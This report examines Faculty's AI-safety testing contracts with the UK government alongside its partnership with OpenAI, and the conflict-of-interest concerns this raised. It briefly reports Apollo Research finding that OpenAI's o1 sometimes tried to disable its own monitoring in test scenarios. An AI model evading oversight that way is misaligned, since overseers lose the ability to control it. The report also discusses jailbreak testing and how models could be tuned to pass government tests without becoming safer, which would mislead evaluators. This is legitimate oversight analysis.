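OpenAI has since formed several larger partnerships like the one it had with Faculty. In February 2026 it announced multi-year alliances with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to sell and install Frontier, its platform for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group would mainly advise on strategy, while Accenture and Capgemini would connect the platform to customers' systems (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*).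 The platform is unrelated to Faculty Frontier, but customers use it to supervise and govern agents, so OpenAI was now selling some of the control that Faculty had offered to add to ChatGPT.

The terms were also clearer than Faculty's. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) promises partners technical resources, information about future products and access to its research teams. Faculty never said whether it got any of these in 2023. Even so, *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*, by the technology research firm Forrester, calls the alliance "vaguely defined" and "a bit of a mystery".

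In May, OpenAI (2026) launched the Deployment Company, a business it controls that started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment and consulting firms. It agreed to buy Tomoro, an AI consultancy, to get about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. They would work inside customers' businesses to find where AI could help, choose a few tasks, then build systems and connect them to the customer's data and controls. Faculty had sold almost the same sequence in 2023 as "evaluate, optimise and integrate". Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that the Deployment Company agreed in July to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would add hundreds more engineers.

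*全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* (赵), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how an OpenAI engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA rebuild a credit-risk tool. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, partly because the new design used AI agents to check other agents' work. BBVA is an investor in the Deployment Company, so it is not a neutral source. At 80% accuracy, the tool still needs people to check its results.

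By June, OpenAI was also trying to spread the skill of connecting GPT to a company's records, which had been unusual in early 2023. OpenAI (2026) committed $150 million to a partner network and aimed to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of the year, about 750 times as many people as Faculty employed.

Being first therefore gave Faculty a short lead at most. Bain, which had announced its own alliance with OpenAI three weeks before Faculty, kept a stronger position. In May 2026 it took a stake in the Deployment Company and obtained priority access to their joint work for its private equity clients (Bain & Company, 2026). Bain could offer OpenAI money and customers on a scale that Faculty could not match. Faculty's lasting asset was a team that could build the systems. Accenture agreed to buy that team four months before OpenAI sought to buy similar ones, so Warner sold when such engineers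 were in demand and before OpenAI became a direct competitor.

Accenture has faced the same pressure despite its size. Its shares fell a record 20% in June on fears that AI was disrupting consulting (Dina, 2026, *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity*). But it later reported quarterly revenue of $18.7 billion, up 6% on a year earlier, and its chief executive, Julie Sweet, called AI a "tailwind" (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*).

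Smaller integrators may still have a place. OpenAI's head of partner programmes, Colleen Kapase, told Haranas that there was room for specialist AI companies of 100 to 150 people. Smaller integrators can also recommend a competitor's model, which the Deployment Company has little reason to do. Forrester's analysts tell technology executives not to make OpenAI their only supplier.

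## Testing AI models for government while working with OpenAI

Between September 2023 and March 2025, the British government hired Faculty three times for research into the safety of advanced AI models. Faculty was working with OpenAI during the same period, and critics saw a conflict of interest. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the OpenAI work influenced what Faculty told the government. But the government has released so little about these contracts that an outsider could not detect such influence.

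### The contract record

All three contracts came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the department that AISI belongs to.

| Dates | Value | How DSIT chose Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed 5 September 2023, no end date given | £487,325 excluding VAT | Direct award |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 excluding VAT | Direct award |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | £298,630, VAT status not stated | Purchasing system |

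The total is about £1.84 million, or about £50,000 less if the last figure includes VAT. The five official notices add up to a higher figure, £3.19 million, because DSIT advertised the January 2024 contract on two procurement websites and posted the November 2024 contract twice in one day.

A direct award is a public contract given to one supplier without a competition. DSIT wrote in *AI Safety Research Services*, its notice for the September 2023 contract, that "the services can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons". It described the work as a link to "a unique capability Faculty have", but didn't say what it was. Procurement law allows a direct award for technical reasons only where there is no reasonable alternative.

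DSIT's reason is plausible for September 2023, when the taskforce that became AISI was three months old and few firms had much practice attacking LLMs. It is harder to accept for the next contract, which was worth more than twice as much and which DSIT justified in the same words. Other firms could do at least some work of this kind by the end of 2024, when OpenAI named five organisations besides Faculty that had red-teamed a single family of models.

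The January 2024 notice has other flaws. It appears under the name of the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy (2024), which the government had broken up almost a year earlier, and its title is just the price, "1054475". It dates the contract to 16 January, but the duplicate notice (DSIT, 2024) gives a start date of 11 January. These are probably clerical errors, but the notices are most of the information available to the public.

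That contract covered four subjects, which DSIT listed without explanation: models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images; jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules; the obfuscation of biological data; and spear-phishing, or sending fraudulent messages written for a particular person.

The November 2024 contract is better documented. According to DSIT (2024), AISI wanted a partner to map the safeguards of "selected closed-source advanced AI systems" and the ways attackers might get around them. A closed-source system is one whose developer keeps the model private. DSIT did not name the systems. OpenAI's main models are closed-source, but so are Anthropic's and Google's.

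For this contract DSIT used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers from which a department can buy directly or run a small competition. DSIT probably ran a competition, because it set a closing date for bids and called the work a "tendered requirement" in an earlier version of the notice (DSIT, 2024). It did not publish the number of bidders.

Faculty did not depend on this income, as the first two contracts were worth the equivalent of about 5% of its £32 million revenue in the year to March 2024. Nobody has disclosed what Faculty earned from OpenAI, so it is impossible to tell which client mattered more to it.

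### Red teaming for OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed Faculty among six red-teaming organisations in the system card for its o1 models, a report on their safety tests. The others were Apollo Research, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and Virtue AI. OpenAI noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its policies or its plans to release the models. OpenAI described the findings of Apollo Research, METR and Gray Swan, but did not describe Faculty's findings or say whether it had paid Faculty.

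Outside testers had access to o1 from October to early December 2024, and Faculty's contract to map safeguards for AISI began on 11 November. Faculty may therefore have spent about three weeks helping OpenAI look for faults in an unreleased model while also studying closed-source systems for the government. However, testers also had access to earlier versions in August and September, and Faculty may have worked only on those.

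AISI also tested o1 before its release, and OpenAI left the results out of the system card. Nothing shows that Faculty took part in that test.

Less is known about Faculty's later red teaming for OpenAI. OpenAI lists outside testers of its o3 model in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. It names METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, along with the British and American government institutes. It does not name Faculty, but it introduces the private testers with "such as", so there may have been others.

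Faculty was still advertising the relationship in January 2026. Its G-Cloud sales document quotes Sam Altman calling Faculty "a natural and wonderful partner". The quote appears on a page about "our customers", which implies that OpenAI paid for at least some of the work. The document was written for government buyers, so Faculty was using praise from OpenAI, whose models AISI tests, to win more public contracts. This is a normal use of a testimonial, but it gives Faculty a good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI.

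### The criticism and the replies

The conflict attracted wider attention in January 2025, when the Guardian published an article about Faculty's work on military drones, *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025). The longer version, which Rainbow Radio Online reposted as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones*, includes comments from two critics and mentions an earlier Politico report in which experts raised a possible conflict.

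Natalie Bennett, a Green party member of the House of Lords, objected to one company holding many government AI contracts while also testing models with AISI. She said Faculty was acting as both poacher and gamekeeper, "doing both roles at the same time", and connected this to a long-standing complaint about the "revolving door" between industry and government. Faculty had unusually good connections in government. It had analysed data for the Vote Leave campaign before the Brexit referendum. Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's adviser, gave it government work during the pandemic and brought Warner into meetings of the government's scientific advisory panel.

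Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, said that companies supporting AISI had to avoid organisational conflicts of interest, in which a firm's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. He said Faculty had "questions to answer" about how it kept its advice to AISI unbiased and how it avoided exploiting what it learned there in its other work. Neither critic accused Faculty of specific misconduct.

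The Guardian disclosed that its owner, the Scott Trust, is an investor in Mercuri, the venture capital firm that held a minority stake in Faculty.

Faculty replied that it had worked on AI safety for a decade, including on countering terrorism and child sexual abuse, and that this was why governments and model developers trusted it. The reply makes a good case for Faculty's competence, but Sanchez-Graells had asked about its independence, and an experienced firm can have a conflict of interest as easily as a new one. DSIT declined to comment on individual contracts.

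The government had offered an earlier defence, which the Guardian quoted without a date or an occasion: "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". This is true and has some merit. Faculty had no model of its own to protect, whereas Google would have gained directly from a bad result if DSIT had hired it to test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI would have been assessing its own product.

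But the defence does not cover a commercial partner. Selling consulting services to a company can compromise an accountant who audits its books, even if the accountant owns no shares in the company and does not compete with it. Faculty was in a similar position if it tested OpenAI's models for the government, because it had publicly promoted itself as OpenAI's partner and built products on OpenAI's models, whether or not it also resold them.

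### Leniency towards a partner

A Faculty tester might stop looking for faults in an OpenAI model too soon, or understate a serious one in a report to AISI. Evidence of this could come from a second team that tested the same model and found faults Faculty should have caught, or from drafts that showed Faculty softening its conclusions. Neither kind of evidence is public. Faculty did not tell the Guardian which companies' models it had tested, so there is no public confirmation that it tested an OpenAI model for the government.

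The risk may have been modest, because red teamers make their reputations by finding faults, and OpenAI published some unflattering results from other testers in the o1 system card. Gray Swan reported that 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for the older GPT-4o. Apollo Research found that o1 sometimes tried to switch off its own monitoring in scenarios designed to encourage this.

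OpenAI can fix a fault that a red teamer reports to it privately before release, and may welcome the warning. But the same fault in a report to the government could delay a release or strengthen the case for regulation. A firm might therefore test OpenAI's models less rigorously for AISI than for OpenAI.

The risk of favouritism also depends on the type of work. If Faculty built automated jailbreaking tools for AISI, AISI's staff could run them on any model and see the results themselves. A written survey of safeguards leaves more room for favouritism, because the writer decides which weaknesses deserve attention.

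### Use of confidential knowledge

Faculty could also have passed information from one client to the other. If it told OpenAI which attacks AISI used, OpenAI could train its models to resist those attacks. The models would then do well in the government's tests without being much safer against other attacks. This could happen without bad intent, because an engineer who has learned a good way to break a model can't easily forget it on the next job.

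The "selected closed-source" systems in the November 2024 contract create a possible conflict of interest whether or not they included OpenAI's. Faculty was either assessing its partner's safeguards or studying the weaknesses of its partner's competitors. How serious the conflict was depends on whether AISI gave Faculty private information or only asked it to study products that anyone could use.

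Staff lists would be the most useful evidence because they would show whether the same people worked for both clients. File access records and a written policy separating the two teams would also help. None of this appears to be public. The order form for the November 2024 contract, the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner* (2024), refers to a schedule of key staff but does not name them. It lists two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, and any separation would have had to cover their staff too.

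### Influence on policy

AISI expected its partner on the November 2024 contract to be "a significant strategic collaborator" whose findings would feed directly into its assessments of AI systems' security. Those assessments could affect what the government requires of AI companies. Faculty sold safety testing, so it stood to gain from stricter rules.

A firm trying to enlarge the market for testing would have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of OpenAI's models, which would work against any wish to protect OpenAI by playing them down. The two pressures might partly cancel out, but that can't be relied on.

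A critic alleging improper influence would need to trace a policy to Faculty's advice and show that the advice was slanted. The public evidence concerns only Faculty's access to government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that Faculty had placed an employee in DSIT, the department responsible for AI policy. A secondee can bring technical knowledge that a department lacks, but is also well placed to learn what it plans to buy or regulate. The placement is stronger evidence for Bennett's complaint about the revolving door than anything in the testing contracts.

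### Safeguards in the contract and at the top of AISI

The order form for the November 2024 contract lists its special terms as "None", so AISI did not use them to add a rule about Faculty's work for model developers. It relied on the government's standard terms for that purchasing system. Such terms normally require a supplier to avoid conflicts of interest and report any that arise, so Faculty probably had a general duty to do so. That duty depends heavily on the supplier recognising its own conflicts. If Faculty and DSIT both believed that only a firm with its own model could have a conflict, Faculty may have had nothing to report.

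DSIT was stricter with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair of the taskforce in June 2023 and stayed on when it became AISI. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he agreed to give up investments directly related to the organisation's work, stay out of purchasing decisions about companies in which he had a stake, and not share non-public information with his outside interests.

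DSIT decided that his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI were directly in scope. He sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although it was not in scope. The sale prices were based on June 2023 values, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job, including Faculty's government contracts.

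It is odd that DSIT considered Faculty out of scope, because the taskforce signed a contract with the company less than three months after Hogarth's appointment. The scope also wasn't limited to companies that build large models, since it included Lakera, which sells security software for those models. Hogarth made the cautious choice by selling his stake anyway. DSIT doesn't give the date of the sale, so he may still have owned the shares when the taskforce first hired Faculty. If he did, he should have stayed out of that decision.

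These rules removed Hogarth's personal interest in Faculty but not Faculty's interest in OpenAI. DSIT could have applied similar rules to the company, for example by having another firm test OpenAI's models or by barring people who had recently worked for OpenAI from the AISI team, but it has not said that it did.

### What later assessors disclosed

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company. Faculty is not one of them. Some of the four published their terms in much more detail than Faculty or AISI had. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are required gaps between two roles that could conflict.

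*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power and workspace. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disagreements with OpenAI to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

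OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. It approves the staff Transluce sends, can ask for redactions of non-public information, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also screens for conflicts of interest. This may keep out people with ties to a competitor, but a company has less reason to reject an assessor who is too friendly to it.

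Critics found the programme too restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations. DSIT could defend its 2023 and 2024 contracts on the same grounds, with more justification.

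One of the four, Goodfire, also looks rather like Faculty. It studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that this seemed "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and been turned down.

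Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses past consulting, recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. Both criticisms are relevant to Faculty, because its integration work was a form of consulting and it hoped for more work from OpenAI. A contract might therefore have met the standard without addressing the connection that worried Faculty's critics.

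### After the Accenture purchase

The November 2024 contract was due to end on 31 March 2025, almost a year before Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty. DSIT awarded £298,630, having estimated the contract's value at between £298,000 and £900,000. That range allowed for a larger job, but it is not evidence that the contract was extended. It is unclear whether Faculty has worked for AISI since the contract's planned end date, either before or after the Accenture purchase. Faculty's January 2026 sales document does not mention AISI.

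Any new contract would create a larger conflict of interest than the old ones did, because Faculty's owner, a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic, now earns money by helping clients adopt the models that AISI tests. The government could still say that Faculty has no model of its own to protect.
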